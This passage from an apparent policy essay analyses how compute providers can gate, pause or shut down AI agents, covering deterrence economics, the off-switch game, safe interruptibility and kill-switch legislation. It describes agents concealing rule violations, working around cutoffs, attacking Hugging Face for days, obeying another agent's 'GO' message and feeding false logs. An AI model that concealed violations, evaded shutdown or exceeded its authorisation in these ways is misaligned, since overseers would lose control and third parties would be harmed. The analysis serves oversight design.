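Concealment reduces the expected penalty by 0.4 × *L*, where *L* is the penalty, so it has a net benefit for the agent once *L* exceeds 2.5. A provider that raises the penalty from 2 to 10 would see fewer open violations and might think the rule was working, when the agent had only started to hide its violations.

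Better signals would help more than a heavier penalty. If concealment cut the chance of detection only to 30%, a penalty of 7 would be enough. If concealment reduced the agent's payoff by 3 units, it would cancel the whole gain, and any penalty above 6 would deter the agent again. This is why faking a good signal should reduce the agent's payoff.

The penalty is also limited. A provider can take away the agent's current task, but it can't fine the agent or send it to prison. If the unfinished task is worth 10 to the agent, the agent loses only 10 when it is cut off, which is too little to deter secret violations in this example. An agent that expects to fail anyway loses almost nothing.

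False alarms weaken deterrence further because they penalise obedient agents too. If an obedient agent has a 5% chance of being cut off, the penalty needed to deter secret violations rises from 20 to 40. At 10%, an obedient agent is as likely to lose its compute as one that breaks the rule secretly, so no penalty is high enough. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, first published in 1970, Stigler (1974) likewise argues that convicting innocent people encourages crime by reducing what an offender loses by committing it.

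### Marginal deterrence

Stigler is better known for his argument about small and large offences. If minor assault and murder are both punished by execution, the punishment gives an attacker no extra reason to stop short of murder. A thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. Economists call the extra discouragement against the worse offence marginal deterrence, and it disappears when every offence carries the same punishment.

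A provider could easily make the mistake of punishing minor violations as severely as serious ones. Suppose it terminates any agent that exceeds its compute allowance and any agent that steals a credential. An agent that has already exceeded its allowance, perhaps by accident, expects to lose its task. Stealing a credential might let it continue elsewhere, and it risks no further penalty. If the provider only throttles agents for exceeding their allowance, the agent can still lose its task by stealing.

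Detection has to increase with the seriousness of the offence too. If each violation has a 10% chance of discovery, an agent that commits ten small ones has about a 65% chance of being caught at least once. An agent that commits one violation ten times as large has only a 10% chance of being caught, unless the provider looks harder for large ones. Stigler noted that this difference gives criminals a strong incentive to attempt rare, large crimes.

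In *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, Mookherjee and Png (1994) worked out the best penalties when the authorities monitor every level of an activity equally but can punish each level differently. A provider whose telemetry covers all its customers is in a similar position. They found that for less harmful acts, the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. A provider following this advice would let small overruns pass.

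These economic models assume that offenders weigh expected gains against expected losses. This assumption fits an agent stuck in a loop less well than one whose training has rewarded it for avoiding the gate. No schedule of penalties would have deterred the accounting agent, because it wasn't weighing the gains and losses of its repeated calls.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues asked when an agent would want to leave its off switch alone. In their game, a robot wants whatever is best for a human but is uncertain how valuable a particular action would be to them. The robot can take the action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

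Suppose the robot thinks the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. Waiting is worth 6 on average if the human knows which it is, allows the good action and blocks the bad one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

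The result weakens when the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly 10% of the time, waiting in this example is worth 5, and it remains better than acting until the error rate reaches 40%. A robot that is 95% sure the action is good will wait only if the human errs less than 5% of the time. A completely certain robot has a reason to wait only if the human never errs. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

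A gate with many false alarms is like a human who makes many mistakes. In the earlier example, when everything flagged by the rule with 1% false alarms was cut off, the harm to innocent customers was far greater than the harm prevented. An agent that shared the provider's values exactly, and had no special knowledge of its own case, would have a reason to get around that gate.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that the original game's assumptions about the robot's beliefs and the human's errors are usually unrealistic. It gives a general solution in which the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) objects that this solution relies on an artificial setting, and instead models the human's choices as messages about their preferences. It still finds that a robot has less reason to defer to an irrational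 human when it is very sure what that human wants.

For resource gating, the bigger problem is who controls the switch. In the game, the person the robot is trying to help controls it, so switching the robot off is evidence that its action was bad for that person. A compute provider isn't the agent's operator and may cut the agent off to protect strangers or the provider's own business. An agent trying to help its operator would learn much less from that, and could reasonably treat the cutoff as a technical fault to work around. Developers also usually train agents to complete tasks rather than to be unsure what their operators value.

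### Learning from interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how interruptions affect an agent that is still learning. In one example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or carry in more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, people shut the robot down and bring it in. The robot may learn from these interruptions to stay inside, which nobody intended.

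Whether gating changes what an agent has reason to do depends on how the agent learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard learning methods, estimate the value of an action as its immediate reward plus a discounted value for what comes next. Q-learning bases that later value on the best available next action, while Sarsa bases it on the next action the agent actually takes, including any forced by an interruption.

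Orseau and Armstrong's proof uses an example in which each step's reward counts half as much as the one before. Action A earns 1 each time. Without interruptions, repeating it forever is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2. Action B earns 0.9 each time, so repeating it is worth 1.8. But after A, there is a 50% chance of an interruption that forces a step with no reward. That step is worth 1, because the agent earns nothing now and then returns to A, whose value of 2 is halved by the delay.

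- Q-learning values A at 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2, so the agent keeps choosing A.
- Sarsa values A at no more than 1 + 0.5 × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1) = 1.75, so the agent switches to B.

The Sarsa agent has learned to avoid the situation in which people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong fixed this with a slightly modified version, Safe Sarsa, which updates its estimates with the action the agent would have chosen without the interruption. They also proved a similar result for an idealised agent that can learn any predictable environment.

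The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa assume a finite number of situations, all reachable from one another, and an agent that never stops trying every action in each one. Interruptions must at first succeed only some of the time, so that they don't prevent this exploration. An interruption replaces the agent's choice of action for a while and then lets the agent continue, so it resembles a freeze much more than a termination.

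Orseau and Armstrong left open whether the result extends to policy-search methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly instead of learning a value for each action. Developers generally use such methods for reinforcement learning on language models, so we can conclude little about today's agents from the proofs. Orseau and Armstrong also warn that simply deleting the interrupted runs from the training data is likely to introduce a bias of its own.

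Safe interruptibility would also remove one possible benefit of gating. An agent that learns as if interruptions never happened won't learn to evade the gate, but it won't learn to behave better because of the gate either. A developer who wants safe interruptibility therefore has to teach good behaviour some other way and can use the gate only to limit damage.

### Rewards for stopping safely

OpenAI's agents rarely gave up in the July tests, even on the hacking tasks that none of its models had solved. *The Troy Moment* (2026) describes this kind of persistence as a precursor to cheating, because an agent that has run out of legitimate options may look for loopholes.

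After the July incident, OpenAI said it was expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completes a task as well as whether it does. OpenAI said these graders reward models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely when necessary.

An example shows why this could help. Suppose an agent earns 1 for solving a task or cheating undetected, and 0 for giving up or being caught cheating. On an impossible task, cheating is the better choice unless the grader catches it every time. If stopping safely earns 0.3, cheating is better only if it has more than a 30% chance of going undetected, so the grader has to catch just over 70% of cheating to make stopping the better choice.

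The reward can also make agents give up too soon. With a reward of 0.3, an agent would do better to stop whenever it had less than a 30% chance of solving the task honestly, even if the task was hard but sometimes solvable. A grader that can tell broken tasks from difficult ones would reduce this problem, but for many research tasks nobody knows in advance whether the task is broken or just difficult.

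Stopping early may lower an agent's success rate only modestly. Lin and colleagues tested a policy that ended a run when the model predicted that it couldn't finish. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs and reduced the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. If agents stopped themselves this well, a provider could save a comparable amount of compute without a gate, though only on tasks the agents expected to fail.

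An agent trained against a monitor may learn to satisfy the monitor without changing what it does. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes a judge instructed to score what a response does and not to take its explanations at face value. That should give a model less reason to produce convincing excuses.

### Secret rules, gradual limits and requests for more

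Publishing a rule helps honest operators comply, but it also lets agents learn how to stay just below a numerical threshold. Secrecy makes this harder, though agents may then act on wrong guesses. In the July incident, some agents had read the public paper and code for their hacking test and concluded that a correct answer wouldn't count unless they had found it in the intended way. Most already had the answer, but the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days to satisfy this check, which OpenAI's version of the grader didn't include.

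A provider could publish which acts it forbids and how it responds, while keeping its numerical thresholds secret. Publishing a ban on stealing credentials reveals little that an agent could exploit, because there is no threshold to stay just below.

Gradual limits preserve marginal deterrence and are easier on innocent agents, but they also let an agent find a secret threshold with little penalty. If the limit lies somewhere between 1 and 128 launches a day, and going over it causes only a short slowdown, an agent can find it in seven tries by halving the range each time. The search would be riskier if going over ended the agent's run. Varying the threshold a little from day to day would make the search less useful without making the response harsher. A gradual limit also shouldn't reward persistence, as RATION's rising thresholds could if an agent learned to ignore the requests to reconsider.

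An agent loses less when the provider preserves its state. Suppose that, in the earlier example, the agent would lose 24 if terminated and 4 if briefly frozen. The freeze would be too mild to deter even open violations, but it would also give an honest agent much less reason to resist. The provider can get most of the deterrence and most of the reduction in resistance by freezing the agent on suspicion and terminating it only after a review confirms the violation.

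A legitimate way to request more compute can replace much of the penalty. If asking is worth an average of 1.5 to the agent, the penalty needed to deter secret violations falls from 20 to 5, because an agent that breaks the rule gives up the value of asking. This works only if the provider grants reasonable requests often enough. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that agents would often ask too late, so the provider could prompt them to ask at fixed points, such as when half the budget is gone.

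The answer also has to come from someone with authority. During the attack on Hugging Face, one agent paused because it doubted whether it should run code on the company's systems. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued. A provider should therefore grant extra compute through its own systems, where a message from another agent has no effect.

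### The operator's incentives

Most agents exist for a single task, so a provider can't punish them afterwards. Ye and Tan point out that this rules out the sanctions that earlier theories of software agents relied on. They instead hold the orchestrator responsible, which is the program or agent that hands out tasks and budgets. The operator behind it pays the bill, keeps the account and can learn from each interruption.

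Suppose an operator runs 100 harmless sessions a day, and each wrongful cut-off costs $5,000. If the provider wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless sessions, the operator can expect one cut-off every 100 days, at an average cost of $50 a day. Supervision that halved the risk would be worth up to $25 a day. The operator might set narrower permissions, or have someone check the agent's plan before a large job.

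With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the operator would lose a session every day. It would then be worth moving to a provider without a gate, even one that charged several thousand dollars a day more. Honest operators who run many agents would have the strongest reason to leave, so the provider with the gate has a commercial reason to keep false alarms rare. The same pressure could lead it to apply the gate less strictly to its largest customers, even when their agents are dangerous.

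Complaints can correct mistakes that the provider wouldn't otherwise notice, but complaining takes time, and an operator who has lost an hour of cheap work may not bother. The provider would then hear mostly from customers with expensive agents. It could get a more balanced picture by asking a random sample of interrupted operators what their agents were doing.

Operators can also make their agents look safer without supervising them any better. An operator might tell its agents to avoid whatever set off the last alarm, or pass the provider's explanation on to them. To reward real supervision, the provider could offer higher limits to operators who keep independent records of their agents' actions and let it check a few runs at random.

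Stigler argued that the justice system should in principle repay the defence costs of people it charges and then acquits. Compensating operators for wrongful cut-offs would make a provider more careful and help restore deterrence. If the provider repaid them fully, operators would again lose nothing by obeying the rule, and the penalty needed in the earlier example would fall from 40 back to 20.

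This reasoning fails when the operator is using a stolen account. The account's owner is harmed by the interruption and complains about it, while the thief only loses the work in progress and has to move to the next account.

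## Who may decide to cut an agent off

A compute provider can cut off an agent under its contract with the customer, under a law that requires it to act, or under an order from a court or public authority. For now, providers act mostly under their contracts, which give them a lot of power to cut agents off but rarely require them to do so.

### What the contracts allow

AWS's customer agreement of June 2026 allows the company to suspend all or part of a customer's access "immediately upon notice", so the notice can arrive at the same moment as the suspension. AWS must first reasonably determine that it has grounds, such as that the customer's use poses a security risk to anyone or could be fraudulent. The DN42 agent's planned scan would very likely have met this test, so AWS had the authority to stop the agent but lacked the information it needed to do so.

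An older Oracle clause for its NetSuite business software, reproduced by the contract collection Law Insider, has looser grounds for suspension but more generous notice terms. Oracle only has to believe that there is a significant threat, an illegal use or a breach of its policies. It promises advance notice when that is practicable and lawful, and reasonable efforts to restore the service promptly. Neither company promises a minimum number of hours' notice. Google says it normally emails a warning first, though Railway says it got none.

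An earlier version of AWS's terms, which ConductAtlas quotes, let AWS suspend a customer for any breach of the agreement and did not require its determination to be reasonable. The breach now has to be material, which gives a customer something to dispute, but only after the suspension.

A customer who wins that argument may not get much. AWS accepts no liability for lost profits or unavailable services, and caps other claims at what the customer paid for the affected services over the previous 12 months. The cap for a small agency that pays $15 a month would be $180.

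AWS may also close an account at once to comply with "requests of governmental entities". It needs only a request to do this, but it promises not to give a customer's data to a government unless a law or a binding order requires it.

### Four roles for a compute provider

Heim and colleagues wanted the law to give compute providers a larger part. They proposed four roles:

- As securers, providers protect AI models and data from thieves.
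- As record keepers, they keep track of who uses how much computing.
- As verifiers, they check who their customers are and whether what customers report about their systems is true.
- As enforcers, they restrict computing for customers who break the rules.

Governments already require airlines to check passengers' identities and refuse boarding in certain cases, and require banks to help stop illegal flows of money. Heim and colleagues argue that compute providers suit a similar role because there are far fewer of them than banks, and each typically serves several AI companies.

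Heim and colleagues' examples of enforcement include a compute provider refusing to run an unlicensed model and disabling an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Refusing the unlicensed model is much easier, because the provider only has to check a document. To recognise the worm, they say, the provider would have to look at the customer's code or data. The provider would take actions defined in advance, such as reporting the violation or limiting the customer's computing, and a regulator could investigate. They offered this as a concept to debate, not as a finished policy.

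### What has become law

The United States came close to requiring compute providers to keep records. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, Harvard Journal of Law & Technology) describes an executive order of October 2023 that told providers to report when foreign customers trained models that could help with cyberattacks. The Commerce Department published a draft rule three months later, but the next administration revoked the order in January 2025.

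Verification has progressed further, through export controls. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* made sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips eligible for case-by-case approval. According to the Federal Register text, the buyer must screen its customers to prevent banned parties from using the chips remotely, and the applicant must list remote users from China, Russia and six other places.

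A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators. Linked data centres count as one, so a provider can't avoid the rule by splitting the work among its own buildings. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

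The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around chip controls by renting the chips abroad. The rule therefore depends on who the customer is, not on what its agents do. An American company's agent could attack hospitals without breaching it, while a Chinese company's harmless customer-service agents would count towards the threshold. Resource gating needs providers to have a duty to stop an agent because of its behaviour, and none of these US rules creates one.

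### Bills on emergency shutdown

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would require large AI companies to be able to stop a model, shut users out of it, and suspend any account or pattern of use that poses certain risks. The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules, and would have to consider also requiring milder measures, including throttling a model's computing power.

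The bill covers only companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from an AI system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop. The company must also operate that system, or something built on it, and offer others access. A company that only rents out machines would probably not be covered, but AWS might be, because of its model-rental service, Bedrock.

The department could order a slowdown or shutdown once it determined that a "covered incident" had occurred. This means that an AI system has done one of the following outside structured testing:

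- interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- hidden its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor
- caused at least ten deaths or $100 million of damage through conduct nobody intended
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The trigger based on deaths and damage comes too late to prevent them. The trigger about goals could come early, but it is very broad. A coding agent that switched off a safety check to finish a job might well meet it. Congressman Ted Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes the power as covering AI that can cause catastrophic harm, but the trigger about goals doesn't require any harm.

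A company that receives an order has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and must obey in the meantime. The department then has five days to answer, and if it doesn't, the request is denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The bill gives no right of petition to the company's customers, whose agents would also stop.

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. The bill might not have covered that breach, which began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. At the end of November the bill was still in committee, and Lieu wanted it passed before the new Congress meets in January.

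*Alex Sobel's amendment* to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let a British minister order the shutdown of data centres, or of AI systems in them, during an AI emergency. ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reports that Lord Clement-Jones put forward a version in the House of Lords. The government rejected the idea in September on the grounds, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if it remained available elsewhere. This is a fair objection to blocking a model that is available abroad, but a weaker one to stopping a single agent in a British data centre, because the agent may not be able to run elsewhere.

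The government has since taken a different approach. In the ministerial statement *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. A week later the government proposed new powers for itself. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says they are meant to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that they would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world.

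### The six steps to cutting the power

The Brown University paper *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines what US authorities could do about an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. It lists the possible responses in order, from the most precise to the bluntest.

| Step | Who would act | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer or operator | The agent hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely |
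| 2. Disconnect it or revoke its credentials voluntarily | Developer or cloud provider | The agent holds credentials or accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on other people's machines |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator is unwilling, out of reach or compromised |
| 5. Force others to disconnect it | Internet carriers and exchanges, the data centre's landlord | One missed connection is enough, and the legal powers are untested or a poor fit |
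| 6. Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator or government | Backup power takes over, or the agent uses computers abroad |

The cloud provider acts voluntarily at the second step of the ladder. If it runs its own data centres, it is also the operator at the fourth step. The ladder has no step for slowing an agent down, though a provider could try this before disconnecting it.

Colgan and colleagues give an example of how the early steps can fail. A mid-sized firm licenses a model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it on leased data-centre capacity. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates more credentials for itself under the firm's billing relationship. It feeds the firm false logs. The model's developer can't intervene, because the licence gives it no control over the adapted agent.

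Nobody has a full list of the agent's credentials, so nobody can revoke them all. A provider could suspend the firm's whole account without that list. This is blunt, and copies of the agent running elsewhere could still use the access it had gained to the victims' systems, but it would stop everything on the account at once. It also needs no new law if the contract has a clause like AWS's.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the companies do nothing about a moderately dangerous system, neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully cut the power fast enough. Officials would first have to find the right building, and because running a model takes much less computing than training one, there are more possible sites and they are smaller. Cutting the grid connection might not be enough, since on-site backup power kept data centres going in two recent events that severed it.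 The realistic route is a court order, which takes time. Colgan and colleagues accept that in a national catastrophe, officials might quickly disregard the legal obstacles.

They also complain that current proposals settle who should decide on a shutdown but not how to carry it out. The AI Kill Switch Act would partly address this for large model companies by requiring them to build the switch beforehand and requiring the department to check that they had obeyed an order. It would help with the firm in the example only if that firm earned $500 million a year from the system.

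### The case against relying on providers

Privacy is the objection with the most legal support. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. Lu argues that it could also apply to a compute provider that the government requires to search customers' data, especially if the provider has no reason of its own to look. Customers who encrypt their data have a stronger claim to privacy. Lu argues that forcing a provider to write decryption tools would also violate the First Amendment, because code is a form of expression and the government generally can't compel speech.

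Lu's solution is to ask providers only for objective measurements, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. Customers already share this information with the provider, so the law protects it less. A gate based on spending or launches could probably work within these limits, but one based on the agent's actions or reasoning, which are better evidence, might not. A legal duty to monitor could even make monitoring harder to defend. A provider that looks for fraud to protect its business is acting for its own purposes, but this is less clear if it looks only because the law requires it.

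Another worry is that a few companies would control who can run an agent. A small customer suspended by a large cloud provider might have to rebuild everything elsewhere.

Cloud providers also compete with their customers. Anthropic, for example, has partnerships with AWS and Google Cloud, while Google sells its own Gemini models. If Google Cloud paused agents running on a rival's model, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was protecting the public or its own sales. A provider could partly address this by applying the same rule to its own agents and publishing how often it stops them and other companies' agents. Heim and colleagues similarly insist that a company should not escape oversight by calling its computing internal use.

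Governments might lean on providers to cut off people who have broken no law. AWS's clause on government requests would let officials get an account closed without going to court. Formal powers also carry risks. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company must be able to suspend any account that the department identifies as likely to break the law or the company's terms of service. Supporters can reply that an emergency order requires a covered incident, is followed by a report to Congress, and can be reviewed by a court. These are real safeguards, but none of them apply to an informal phone call to a cloud company. A law that made providers publish every government request would reduce the risk from both formal powers and informal requests.

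A provider risks legal claims both when it suspends an agent and when it leaves one running. AWS's contract protects it fairly well if it suspends the wrong customer. If AWS fails to act and the agent harms a stranger, the contract makes the customer cover AWS's losses from the stranger's claim. That protection is worth little if the customer is a thief or has no money, and the stranger isn't bound by the contract and may still sue. A provider that is unsure of its legal position may do nothing until somebody complains.

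Lawmakers could protect providers that pause an agent in good faith, but a provider that can't be sued for overreacting has less reason to avoid it. The AI Kill Switch Act would also do little to discourage overreaction. A company could pay up to $20 million a day for ignoring an order, but the bill has no penalty for shutting out far more users than necessary. A fairer rule would protect a short pause and make the provider pay for a longer one that turned out to be wrong.

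### Three ways to divide the decision

The table compares three options: leaving the decision to the provider, imposing a legal duty to act on defined triggers, and letting an independent body order or lift a suspension. The ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried the last two on agents.

| | Speed | Accountability | Likely errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider discretion | Seconds to minutes | Weak, because the provider judges its own decisions | Too harsh on small customers, too lenient on large ones |
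| Duty with defined triggers | Just as fast, if the provider can detect the trigger | Better, because others can check whether the trigger occurred | Misses harm that nobody defined, and stops too many agents if only inaction brings a fine |
| Independent body | Hours or days | Best, if it publishes its reasons and courts can review them | Fewer long wrongful suspensions, but more harm before it acts |

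The independent body is too slow to be the first to act. The accounting agent did all its damage within an hour, before any outside body could have met. Even an incident that lasts a week can be over before such a body responds. If the AI Kill Switch Act had applied to OpenAI, which discovered the Hugging Face breach on 19 July, the company's report would have been due by 3 August, more than three weeks after the breach began.

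A duty to cut an agent off works best for triggers that a provider can recognise without interpretation, such as an agent using a credential its owner has reported stolen. It works badly for a trigger like "a goal nobody intended", because a provider rarely knows what anyone intended. A cautious company would stop almost anything unusual if the trigger were vague and the fine large. Providers still need discretion to act on new kinds of harm, because no list of triggers will include them.

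Provider discretion, defined triggers and an independent body can be combined. The provider could pause an agent on its own authority for, say, 24 hours, and would have to do so when a defined trigger occurred. To extend the pause, it would have to convince the independent body; otherwise the agent would resume. The body could also order a suspension that the provider was reluctant to make, for instance because the customer running the agent pays it $2 million a month. Requiring approval only for longer pauses lets the provider respond quickly, but makes it justify a pause before the harm from the interruption grows very large.

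Reviewing a suspension after it had begun would not have prevented Railway's outage, because a suspension of about 20 minutes was enough to cause it. To protect customers like Railway, the reviewing body would have to set limits beforehand, such as a ban on suspending the whole account without a person's approval.

The workload depends on the gate's accuracy. In the earlier example, a rule with a false-alarm rate of 0.01% stopped about 100 innocent customers a day. If a fifth of them appealed and each appeal took two hours, five people could hear them all. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the body would need about 500 people for a single provider.

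The body that decides would also have to be independent of whoever wants the agent stopped. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security both issues the order and hears the first appeal, and Sobel's amendment would give the power to a minister. Under both proposals, an operator's only recourse outside the government would be a court.
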